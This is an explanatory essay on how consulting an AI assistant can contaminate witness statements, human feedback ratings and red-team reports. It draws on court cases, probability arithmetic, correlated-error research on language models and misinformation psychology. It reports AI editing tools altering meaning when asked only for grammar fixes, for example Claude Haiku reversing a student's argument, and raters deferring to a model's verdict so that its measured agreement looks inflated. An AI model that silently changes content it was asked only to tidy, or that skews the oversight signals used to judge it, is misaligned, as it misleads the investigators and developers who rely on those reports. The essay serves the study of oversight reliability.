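# Does consulting an AI assistant first contaminate human testimony and feedback?

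## What makes a statement someone's own evidence

Testimony is a person's statement of what they saw, know or judge, offered to someone else as evidence. Courts, surveys and accident reporting depend on it. So does the training of AI systems, for which companies ask people which of a program's answers is better. Many people now consult an AI assistant before giving testimony. An AI assistant is a chatbot or writing tool built on a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text. People ask it to correct a draft, point out what is missing or practise questions with them. Lawyers have long worried that talking to a solicitor, a police officer or another witness can change a witness's account, and the same worry now applies to consulting an AI assistant.

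Suppose two people see a van hit a cyclist at a junction. One writes that the van was going quite fast and that she thinks the light had changed. The other writes that he heard the brakes before he looked up, and that the light was amber, or maybe red. That evening, each asks the same chatbot to tidy the English. In both edited versions, the van enters the junction at speed on a red light. The investigator who reads them the next morning sees two witnesses who agree, and can't tell that the chatbot produced the agreement.

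A similar question came before the High Court in *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin* (2026), a dispute between two brothers over their father's burial. One brother and his former wife had each put a draft witness statement through ChatGPT. They said they had used it for grammar, spelling and presentation, and that it had not added, removed or moved a word. Both statements referred to the program by the same odd phrase, a "digital assistant". The judge did not have the first drafts and could not rule out that the phrase had come from ChatGPT. He could not be sure that either statement was in the witness's own words, and he treated the evidence of both with caution. Former spouses can also arrive at a shared phrase without any software, which makes it harder to tell where the phrase came from.

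A report is independent evidence when it does not share errors with the other reports, or the source, it is used to check. Two witnesses who stood on different corners and spoke to nobody would have to make separate mistakes for both to say wrongly that the light was red, but a single mistake by a shared adviser could mislead them both. The rule in English criminal courts is that witnesses should give their own evidence, "so far as practicable uninfluenced by what anyone else has said", as Lord Justice Judge held in a 2005 judgment that the Court of Appeal quoted in *R v FGD* (2026). For much the same reason, researchers who have two people classify the same interviews keep them apart until both have finished. AI developers who collect several opinions on one answer and take the majority are relying on individual errors to cancel out, which happens only if people err in different directions.

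Contamination is a change in a person's report that comes from another source and not from what the person saw or judged. A contaminated report can be more accurate than the one it replaced. Lord Justice Judge's list of the dangers of training witnesses includes the honest witness who shifts his emphasis towards "a different, more accurate, or simply better remembered perception of events". If the light at the junction was red, the tidied statements are more accurate than the drafts, but the investigator still has less evidence than she thinks, because the second statement no longer tests the first. If the light had been amber, both statements would still have said red. So proof that an assistant is reliable cannot settle whether people should consult it before they testify. Its help may be welcome to someone who wants the best single answer, but it leaves an investigator unable to check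 one statement against another.

### Five things a consultation can change

An assistant can change the details in the report, for example by turning amber into red or adding a time of day. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 student essays written in 2021, with an expert's comments on each, and asked for edits of varying depth. One student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison and dropped the "perhaps", writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but that America was still not ready.

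A statement's wording can change while its details stay the same. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for the most tear-jerking statement possible. The sentencing judge apparently recognised the rhetoric and relied only on a few facts the victim had given in her interview, including that her attacker wore a balaclava.

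Readers do treat wording as evidence, though, and AI rewriting can change wording that matters in witness statements. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had three models from different companies rewrite 300 first-person stories. The rewrites mostly kept the content, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 against their originals on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. But phrases such as "I saw" and "I walked" became less common, while hindsight phrases such as "looking back" became more common. In a witness statement, "I saw the light turn red" reports a perception, while "the light had turned red" may report an inference, and a cross-examiner would want to know which. The shifts were modest, about 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large, and the stories were low-stakes oral histories, recollections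 and Reddit posts.

A witness's report can differ from her memory. She may sign a statement that says "red" out of haste or politeness while still picturing amber, and go back to amber if someone asks her again without the document. Or she may come to remember red. The misinformation effect is the tendency to report false details encountered after an event as part of the event. One leading explanation is a failure of source monitoring, the mental work of deciding where a remembered idea or detail came from. According to *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), people infer a memory's origin from its qualities: how much sensory detail it has, what time and place attach to it, what they felt, and whether they recall the effort of thinking it up. When those cues are weak, they rely on familiarity and on how easily the memory comes to mind.

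Chatbot text is a hard case for this kind of inference. It fits the topic and reads smoothly, and people usually edit it right away, which adds a trace of their own effort to a sentence they didn't write. Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 people to produce ideas and write them up, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without, and tested them a week later on what had come from the chatbot. When people had both thought of an idea and written it up alone, their estimated chance of correctly naming the idea's source was 92%. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written it up, the chance was 38%, worse than a coin flip, and people tended to claim the chatbot's idea as their own. The ideas were about problems such as plastic in the ocean. A memory of a collision might be better protected because it includes sights and sounds.

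A statement can become more confident without any new fact to support it. An edit may delete "I think", or the witness may feel surer after an assistant approves of the account. The complainant in *R v FGD* had used AI to prepare for cross-examination, and the resulting document included an offer of a summary that would show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". That offer contains no information about the night in question, but it could change how the complainant sounded to a jury.

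Increased agreement between people is the change that nobody can find by studying a single statement. Psychologists use the term memory conformity for the way witnesses' accounts converge after they have discussed the event. A shared assistant can cause a similar convergence in the accounts of people who have never met. Different assistants can also make accounts more alike, at least in style. Van Nuenen counted 13 features of style, and all three models he tested moved each feature in the same direction. When he tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone, he succeeded for 14% of GPT-5.4's rewrites and for fewer than 2% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results concern style and don't show that three assistants would agree about the traffic light.

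### Kinds of contact

"I used AI" may describe anything from correcting a comma to rehearsing an answer. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, a February 2026 interim report by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, distinguishes between these uses by whether they affect the content of the evidence. It treats tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe or format as "administrative uses", which need no declaration. Using AI for "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence" is outside that category. The principle is sound enough, but limiting a current tool to administrative tasks does not ensure that it leaves the content unchanged. An old spell-checker only flags misspelt words, whereas a language model instructed to fix the grammar may reverse the argument, as Claude Haiku did. Abdulhai and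 colleagues found shifts in meaning even with their lightest instructions.

Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements*, a commentary on the Godwin case, sets out the opposing argument that word processors already autocorrect, predict text and suggest synonyms, and that lawyers help clients phrase things every day. Both points are true, and they are a reason to sort consultations by what the helper supplies, whether the helper is a person or software.

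- In spell-checking, the assistant supplies letters and punctuation, at least in theory.
- In rephrasing, it supplies words for a thought the person has already set down, and may strengthen or soften the thought in passing.
- In drafting, it also chooses what belongs in the account and in what order, and it may fill gaps. The person's task shifts from recalling to approving.
- Being questioned can leave every word of the answer to the person. A question such as "What happened next?" adds little. "How fast was the van going when it ran the red light?" has already put the red light in.
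- Rehearsing answers combines suggestion with repetition. The complainant in *R v FGD* had 24 likely questions with a suggested answer to each. Lawyers call it coaching when someone suggests to a witness what to say, as opposed to explaining how giving evidence works, and English criminal courts forbid it.
- Seeing the AI's verdict before giving one's own need involve no writing help at all. A person can compose every sentence alone and still have started from the machine's conclusion.

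Some evidence suggests that these differences matter in practice. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. Those who relied on it heavily were 69% more likely than the unaided group to end up neutral on the question. The 28 who used it lightly, for advice or as a search engine, wrote essays much like those of the unaided group. This doesn't establish that asking for advice is safe, because participants chose how to use the chatbot, and people with firm views may have been less inclined to let it write for them. The light users also seem to include 12 who refused to use the chatbot at all, which could make light use look more harmless than it is.

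### What I saw, and which is better

Someone who reports a fact has a memory, however poor, from before they consulted the AI. Contamination overlays or replaces that memory, and a record made before the consultation lets others see the difference. The Court of Appeal emphasised this in *R v FGD*. The complainant had given police a recorded interview, apparently years before turning to AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were open to doubt.

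A report of judgement, unlike a report of memory, may have no earlier version to corrupt or return to. When a company asks someone which of two answers is better, that person has no opinion until they read the answers, and if an assistant's verdict is on the screen at that moment, it shapes their first opinion. The only available comparison is with an unassisted baseline, which is a set of judgements collected from people who have not seen the assistant's verdict. It is also less clear that anything improper has happened. People are entitled to hear an argument and be persuaded by it, and the judgement they then give is sincerely theirs, though it isn't independent of the assistant.

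The Civil Justice Council's proposals are stricter for factual witnesses, whose observations nobody can repeat, than for expert witnesses, whose reasoning another expert can check. Lawyers would declare that AI had not generated the content of a factual witness's trial statement. An expert witness could use AI if the report named the tools and explained how they were used.

The criteria behind a judgement can shift as well as its result. Abdulhai and colleagues compared pairs of peer reviews of roughly 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Detection software had classed one review in each pair as human and the other as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores about one point higher and put less weight on how clear or significant the work was. Because AI had apparently written these reviews outright, they indicate the direction in which an assistant would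 influence a reviewer who consulted it, but not how strong that influence would be.

### Human feedback, red-team reports and oversight signals

AI developers rely on reports of both sorts. Human feedback means people's ratings, comparisons or corrections of AI output, which developers use to train or test a model. It often comes from raters, people a company pays or asks to label data or judge output, but developers also collect it from ordinary users. Comparisons are popular because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out, people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing a good one.

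The training works in stages. The model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks one. From many such choices a second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts what people will prefer. In the standard version, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

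σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, that stops it from drifting too far from where it began.

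Suppose raters would split evenly between two answers on their own, but 73% pick the one an AI assistant recommends. The reward model learns a one-point difference in quality, although the raters' unaided choices would have shown none. Nothing in the data shows that the difference came from the assistant's recommendation, and training will then favour similar answers in conversations with people who took no part in the comparison.

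A red-team report is a written account by people who tried to make a system fail or misbehave. Part of it is usually a log of what the testers typed and how the system responded, which others can check. The rest is testimony about what the tester thinks went wrong, how serious it was, and whether it felt like a fluke. Some of the most useful passages may be the clumsy ones, where a tester has noticed something that has no name yet. An assistant that replaces particulars with abstractions, as van Nuenen's three models tended to, could edit those out. Ratings and red-team reports are both oversight signals, meaning human reports that an organisation relies on to learn whether an AI system is behaving acceptably. So are a hospital's incident report and an engineer's note that a program deleted files nobody had asked it to touch.

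The chatbot that tidied the two statements about the van had no connection with the van, but a person giving oversight signals may consult the system they are judging or a closely related one, such as an earlier version or a model trained on its output. If a rater doubts the dose in a medical answer, for example, she might ask a chatbot to check it. If the same model wrote the answer and had learned the wrong dose, it is likely to confirm the figure, even if it doesn't favour its own answers.

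Developers sometimes use a model's preferences on purpose, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists both humans and language models as sources of preferences. The developer then knows which labels came from a machine, but when a rater privately consults a model, the label is recorded as a human's. Consulting a different company's model would presumably help, though how much depends on whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes, which van Nuenen's measurements of style don't show.

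## How much evidence is lost when witnesses share an adviser

Probability theory can measure how much evidence the investigator at the junction loses when both witnesses used the same chatbot to help with their statements. She needs the likelihood ratio of the two "red" statements, which is the probability of getting both if the light was red divided by the probability of getting both if it was not. Suppose each witness says "red" with probability 0.8 when the light was red and 0.2 when it was not. One statement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the investigator initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, that statement should raise her probability that the light was red to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1.

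With two statements, she can multiply the ratios only if the witnesses are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true colour of the light, hearing one witness does not change the probability of what the other will say. Zach Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* (2019) that the definition has to take the true colour as given because reliable people tend to agree just by both being right. Two witnesses who are each right 80% of the time will agree in 68% of cases even if they have never met. Conditional independence allows this agreement and rules out only agreement that the colour of the light does not explain.

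For two conditionally independent witnesses, each right with probability 0.8, the ratio is 0.64/0.04 = 16. If half the time both witnesses repeat one assistant, which is also right with probability 0.8, and otherwise speak for themselves, the ratio drops to 6. The probability that both say the light was red is then 0.72 if it was (half of 0.64 plus half of 0.8) and 0.12 if it was not (half of 0.04 plus half of 0.2). If they always repeat the assistant, the ratio drops to 4, the same as for a single statement.

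| How the two statements came about | Probability of two "red" statements if the light was red | The same if it was not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of red, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each witness speaks for herself | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 94% |
| Half the time, both repeat an assistant as reliable as they are | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 | 86% |
| Both always repeat that assistant | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |
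| Half the time, an assistant writes "red" in both whatever happened | 0.82 | 0.52 | 1.6 | 61% |

The more often witnesses repeat the assistant, the less evidence they provide and the more often they agree. They agree 68% of the time when they speak for themselves, 84% when they repeat the assistant half the time, and 100% when they always repeat it. An investigator who finds agreement reassuring will therefore be most reassured when the evidence is weakest.

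The table's last row probably fits the junction case better, because a chatbot that wasn't there has no information about the light. If it writes "red" because vans in such stories tend to run red lights, two statements made with its help are together weaker evidence than one made without it.

With ratings, the assumption of equal reliability can fail in the other direction, because an assistant may know more than the rater. If two people always copy an assistant that is right 95% of the time, their answers give a ratio of 19, compared with 16 from two independent witnesses. But the first copied answer already gives 19, so the second adds no evidence, and the developer could have got the same answer by asking the assistant directly.

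### Counting witnesses whose errors overlap

With more than two witnesses, it helps to ask how many independent ones they are worth. Suppose n people estimate the van's speed, all equally precisely, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging independent estimates divides the variance, a measure of the expected error, by n. With correlated errors the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single estimate, so the group does only as well as a smaller number of independent witnesses:

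effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten witnesses with a correlation of r = 0.3 between them provide as much evidence as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent witnesses. A hundred provide as much as about 3.3, and the limit for any number of witnesses with that correlation is 1/0.3, also about 3.3.

For yes-or-no reports the formula is only approximate, because the exact likelihood ratio depends on how the correlation arises. It is close for the two witnesses who repeat an assistant half the time. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the formula counts them as 1.33 independent witnesses. Their exact likelihood ratio is 6, equivalent to about 1.29 independent statements.

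Overlapping errors also undermine the usual argument for trusting majorities. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem, which states that if voters are conditionally independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Eleven raters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 99% of the time. If all eleven repeat one equally reliable assistant on half the questions, the figure falls to 89%. Adding more raters can't raise it above 90%, because on the copied questions the panel is only as accurate as the assistant.

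The result is different if each rater decides separately whether to copy. When the assistant is wrong, a rater gets the answer right only by ignoring it and then judging correctly. If 30% of raters copy, that happens 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time, so the majority will be right if the panel is large enough, although with eleven raters it would be right only about two times in three. If 40% copy, it happens 48% of the time, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely. The tipping point is 37.5%. To work out how far to trust the majority, a developer therefore needs to know whether raters copy on the same questions, as well as how much they copy.

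*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) finds that shared evidence limits a jury's accuracy even when no juror copies another. Real jurors hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits, so if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, it can mislead all of them, however many there are. Someone who knew that the defendant was guilty, and then saw ten jurors vote to acquit, would expect the eleventh to acquit too, so the votes are not independent given the truth. The model assumes instead that they are independent given the evidence, and that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. Under those assumptions, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches but never exceeds the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

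An AI summary that every rater reads before judging an answer becomes part of their shared evidence. If one summary in ten leaves out the decisive fault and the raters see nothing else, even a very large panel will be wrong about one time in ten. The summary may still make each rater more accurate. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a fundamental tension between voters' competence and their independence, and a good assistant can easily increase competence while reducing independence.

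### When the adviser is also on trial

So far the assistant has stood outside the question. In AI development it may be the very thing people are judging. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people agree with a model's verdicts on whether a reply breaks a safety rule. Unaided raters agree with the model 70% of the time. The developer then displays the model's verdict beside each reply, and 30% of raters adopt it outright while the rest judge as before. Measured agreement becomes

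0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79.

The model appears nine points better even though it hasn't changed. The calculation assumes that raters who adopt the model's verdict would otherwise have disagreed with it as often as everyone else. If only raters who already agreed with the model adopted its verdicts, there would be no inflation.

Raters' deference also distorts comparisons between models. If unaided raters agree with one model 50% of the time and another 90% of the time, deference raises those rates to 65% and 93%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 28 because the worse model gains more.

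Collecting more ratings makes the 79% more precise but does not show how much of it comes from copying. The same figure could come from raters who agree with the model 79% of the time and never copy, or from raters who agree half the time and copy 58% of the time. Measuring how often raters agree with each other, a common quality check, would not reveal the copying either. If there are two possible verdicts and nothing else links the raters' judgements, two raters in this example agree with each other 58% of the time unaided and 67% of the time with the model's verdict on the screen, which looks like an improvement in the data. The developer needs ratings made without the model's verdict to tell these cases apart.

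### A person who checks the draft

Few people copy an assistant's draft blindly. Most change some of it and approve the rest, so it seems harsh to count their approval as no evidence. Philosophers had a version of this argument before chatbots, when they asked whether a novice who hears two experts disagree should side with the one most other experts support.

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose X is the guru and Y is a follower, and both accept some claim. The likelihood ratio for their two beliefs together is the ratio for X's belief alone, multiplied by

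When witness X has already accepted a claim, the likelihood ratio below measures how much evidence witness Y's acceptance adds:

P(Y accepts the claim, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y accepts the claim, given that X does and it is false).

A slavish follower accepts the claim whether it is true or false, so this factor is 1/1 and the follower adds nothing. Goldman pointed out that a follower who accepts only 80% of the guru's opinions, or 40%, also adds nothing if he accepts the true and false ones at the same rate. He called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Goldman granted that a follower adds weight if he examines the guru's reasons, looks for objections the guru missed and finds answers to them. The dispute is mostly about followers who do less than that.

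David Coady rejected Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree* (2007). Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with a weather forecaster. Goldman's calculation treats the novice's estimate of the forecaster's reliability as fixed. But if sensible people who know the forecaster's record trust him, the novice has a reason to think better of him, because they are good judges of forecasters even if they can't forecast the weather themselves. Coady calls this skill meta-expertise. Most climate scientists use it when they accept results they have not personally checked. Andrew Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, found Coady's argument persuasive.

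Jennifer Lackey, whose 2013 argument Barnett describes, went further and argued that an opinion can still have value as evidence even if it depends completely on someone else's. She distinguishes people who parrot a source from people who rely on it autonomously, which involves assessing its reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing what it says with what they already believe. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he double-checked the answer first, his agreement surely counts for something, and Lackey thinks it also counts if he only made sure that Beth was good at logic.

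Barnett replies that Chad's agreement adds evidence unless an observer could have been certain of it in advance. If Chad double-checks Beth's answers but never changes one, his agreement adds nothing, but if he catches half of her mistakes, it adds something. If he merely vets Beth, his agreement is informative to an observer who didn't know how the vetting had turned out, but not to one who already knew that he trusted her.

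Barnett's test seems the most useful of these for AI assistants, and it leaves Coady's argument with little force in their case. An investigator learns almost nothing about a popular chatbot's reliability from the fact that a witness used it, because the investigator could have guessed that the witness would use one. The witness also can't base her trust on the chatbot's past accuracy about that junction, because she has no record of it. A doctor's choice might be different if she had tested several assistants on cases with known outcomes and chosen the best. Her choice would then be evidence about the assistant, but a developer would need to count it only once, not again with every answer she approved.

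When someone checks a draft, Goldman's extra factor is the rate at which she approves true claims divided by the rate at which she approves false ones. Suppose a claim in the draft has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own.

- A user who approves every true claim and catches half of the false ones multiplies the ratio by 1/0.5 = 2, giving 8.
- If she catches only one false claim in ten, she multiplies it by 1/0.9, giving about 4.4.
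- If she strikes out half the claims without regard to their truth, the factor is 0.5/0.5 and the ratio stays at 4, however heavily she has edited.

The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of checking. Suppose two users separately check the same draft and each catches half its errors. If the second user catches half of the errors that the first one missed, only a quarter get past both, and the ratio rises to 16. If both users miss the same errors, the ratio stays at 8. This second case seems likely when the errors are plausible. Alexandra makes a related criticism of Coady's view that rumours become more credible as they spread because people don't pass on implausible ones. He argues that false rumours can sound plausible and flourish in a group that shares false beliefs. Someone who approves a chatbot's sentence because it sounds right is applying the same weak test, and chatbots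 produce sentences that sound right whether or not they are true.

To check an assistant's answer usefully, a person also needs something to compare it with. The witness has her own memory of the junction, at least until the draft alters it, but a rater who knows nothing about a drug may have only the assistant's explanation. She may find that explanation convincing and agree sincerely. Barnett asks how likely she would have been to find a bad explanation convincing. If she would have been just as likely to, her agreement provides no more evidence than a copy of the assistant's answer.

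### Different assistants, the same mistakes

People who consult different assistants may not be independent of one another. In an example from Barnett, millions of people who have never met judge the sex of a chicken from the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Their unanimous verdict is worth no more than one person's, because the method will mislead all of them about the same chickens. Two assistants from different companies may likewise be wrong about the same things if their developers trained them on much the same text in much the same way.

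Researchers have measured the overlap, mostly with exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the larger leaderboard they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

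Some of this overlap arises because certain wrong options seem plausible to anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each pair of models with the rest. On its scale, zero means that a pair shares wrong answers no more often than the other models' answers to the same questions would predict. The correction is useful for choosing a second assistant but not for an investigator, because an error common to every assistant will appear in every statement.

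Taking a vote between models helps little when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 95% of the time even if each model had been right only 70% of the time.

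Forecasting research provides a correlation for the effective-number formula. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that level, three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, and two people who each relied entirely on a different model would count as about 1.1. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people count as between 1.9 and 2.5. This contrast may be exaggerated because the human figures come from earlier research on different questions. Part of any such correlation also comes from the events being forecast, because every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when something improbable happens.

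Kim and colleagues also tested a situation close to that of the rater who asks one company's model to check another's answer. They used each model as a judge, with its answers as the marking key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect was especially strong for models from its own company. The judge also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. Raters who use last year's assistant to judge this year's better model could therefore mark it down for correct answers.

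All these measurements come from tasks with a definite answer, unlike rewriting a witness statement. Two assistants that make the same mistakes about Colombian law may not add the same red light to a description of a collision.

Consulting an assistant need not weaken agreement as evidence. Barnett describes two contrarian students who are each right five times in six but never make the same mistake. When they agree, they are certain to be right, so their agreement is stronger evidence than that of two independent students. He grants that such a pair is unrealistic, but thinks students with complementary skills, who almost never go wrong in the same area, could come close. A rater and an assistant with different weaknesses might also come close, provided the rater reached her answer before she saw the assistant's.

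## Experiments on suggestion between people

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how often people take details from someone else and whether they notice. In most of their experiments, people watch a film of an accident or a crime, hear or read something false about it, and then report what they saw.

### Misleading questions and misleading details

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, changing only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 miles an hour on average, compared with 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the actual speed had little effect on the estimates. A crash at 20 miles an hour drew a higher average estimate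 (37.7) than one of the crashes at 40 (36.1).

A student who can't decide between 30 and 40 miles an hour may take the verb as a hint, with no change in memory. To test whether memory changed too, Loftus and Palmer showed another 150 students a film of a crash. They asked 50 of them the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question, and the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film contained none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the rest. Higher speed estimates explained only part of the difference. Among students who had estimated 6 to 10 miles an hour, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. Still, 34 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group correctly said no, and the 6 in the third group who reported glass had not heard either verb in a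 question.

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) reports an experiment in which some students were asked a question containing a false detail. The researchers showed 195 students slides of a red Datsun that stopped at a junction and then knocked down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. The students then answered twenty questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign or, in the other version, at the yield sign. About 20 minutes later, they had to pick the slide they had seen from a pair. Of those whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong sign, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

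Another experiment in the same paper more closely resembles a witness reading an edited account. Eighty people saw slides of a different accident and then read a three-paragraph description, supposedly written by someone who had been given much longer to look at the slides. Their choices were correct 55% of the time when the description got an object wrong, for example by replacing a pair of skis with a shovel, and 71% of the time when it didn't mention the object.

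The meta-analysis *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies that followed this pattern, with about 59,000 participants, and finds a fairly large average effect of 0.735. The results vary so much between studies that the meta-analysis suggests treating the misinformation effect as a group of related phenomena.

### What happens to the original memory

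If a traffic light was amber but a witness reports red after reading a document that says so, the new detail may have overwritten her memory of amber. She may instead have stored both colours and misjudged which one she saw at the junction, which is a source-monitoring error. She may never have noticed the colour, or have forgotten it, and filled the gap with what she read. Or she may remember amber and go along with the document. The difference matters to an investigator because better questioning might recover a memory that survives alongside a false one, but not a memory that is gone.

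Loftus and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that misled people remembered the correct sign but went along with the questionnaire. After the recognition test, they told 90 people what the study was about and asked which sign they had seen and which their questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had picked the wrong sign, only two now said correctly that they had seen one sign and read about the other. But people who never noticed the sign in the slides would also fail this check. When the researchers asked a further 90 people to fill in a diagram of the accident straight after the slides, 45% drew or named the correct sign. Some of the rest had probably noticed it and left it out, but many may have had no memory of the sign, leaving a gap that a questionnaire could fill.

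In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued, in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, that the standard test could not show whether misinformation damages memory. In their experiments people saw slides that included, say, a hammer, and some then read about a screwdriver instead. The standard test asked them to choose between the two. If 40% of each group remember the hammer, people who read nothing false will score 70%, because half of the other 60% will guess correctly. But if everyone in the misled group who has forgotten the hammer picks the screwdriver, that group will score only 40%, even though the text made none of them forget the hammer.

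In McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test, people chose between the hammer and a new object, such as a wrench. Because the screwdriver was not an option, people who had forgotten the hammer could only guess, whatever they had read. The misled group would score 50% if the text had erased the hammer from all their memories, and 70%, like the people who were not misled, if it had erased nothing. Over six experiments, misled people did about as well as the others, and McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that the misleading text had not impaired memory for the original object. By the same logic, a witness who picks red when asked "amber or red?" might still pick amber when asked "amber or green?".

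Their result is stronger evidence against wholesale erasure than against subtler damage. Later researchers found that misled people could be as accurate as the others on the modified test but took longer to answer, which suggests some interference. Consistent with the source-monitoring account, Shao and colleagues found distinct traces of the event and of the later text in the hippocampus, a part of the brain central to memory (*Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*).

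Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the traffic-sign experiment online with a crash filmed in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. When participants had four options and bet points on their answers, the effect shrank but did not disappear, so going along with the other witnesses explains part of it. The researchers then showed people the misleading material before the original event and found no effect. If people reported whichever detail was more active in memory, they should have made some errors in this order too. Wiechert and colleagues therefore favour the view that later misinformation either overwrites the original memory or blocks access to it, though they warn that the order itself may explain the result. Blocking seems easier to reconcile with the modified test, because a picture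 of the hammer could help people recall the original memory.

### Witnesses who compare notes

*Memory conformity* (Gabbert, Memon and Allan, 2003) tested whether witnesses adopt details from a partner who honestly describes what they saw. The members of each pair watched different films of the same crime, each containing details that the other lacked. Some pairs then discussed the crime before each person took a memory test alone. Of the witnesses who had talked, 71% reported something they had learned only from the discussion. Such a detail may have been true of the crime, since it was in the partner's film, but the second witness's report of it isn't independent of the first's. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than those aged 18 to 30.

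Discussion also has benefits that are overlooked in the usual advice to keep witnesses apart. *Recounting a Common Experience* cites research in which police-style interviews of two witnesses together produced more accurate testimony than separate interviews, because the partners weeded out each other's errors. But a joint interview leaves the investigator without a separate second account.

People don't adopt everything a partner mentions. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Eyewitnesses Talk, Justice Is Distorted* summarises a review by Daniel Wright and colleagues, who found that people weigh the other person's confidence and apparent expertise, and the social cost of disagreeing. Beliefs about who had the better view matter even when they are wrong. *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation* describes an experiment in which participants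 and their partners saw a set of pictures for the same length of time. Participants who were told they had seen the pictures for half as long as their partner adopted more of the partner's errors. *Blame Conformity* reports that a young adult's false statement led people to blame an innocent bystander, while an elderly adult's did not.

*False Memory ≠ False Memory* reports that written misinformation caused more errors than a confederate, a person secretly working with the researchers, though some studies have found that a person in the room is more persuasive than text. On tests with three misleading items, written misinformation added an average of 0.60 errors and the confederate added 0.32. Social pressure can make suggestion stronger, but text can evidently mislead people without it.

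### Feedback and repetition

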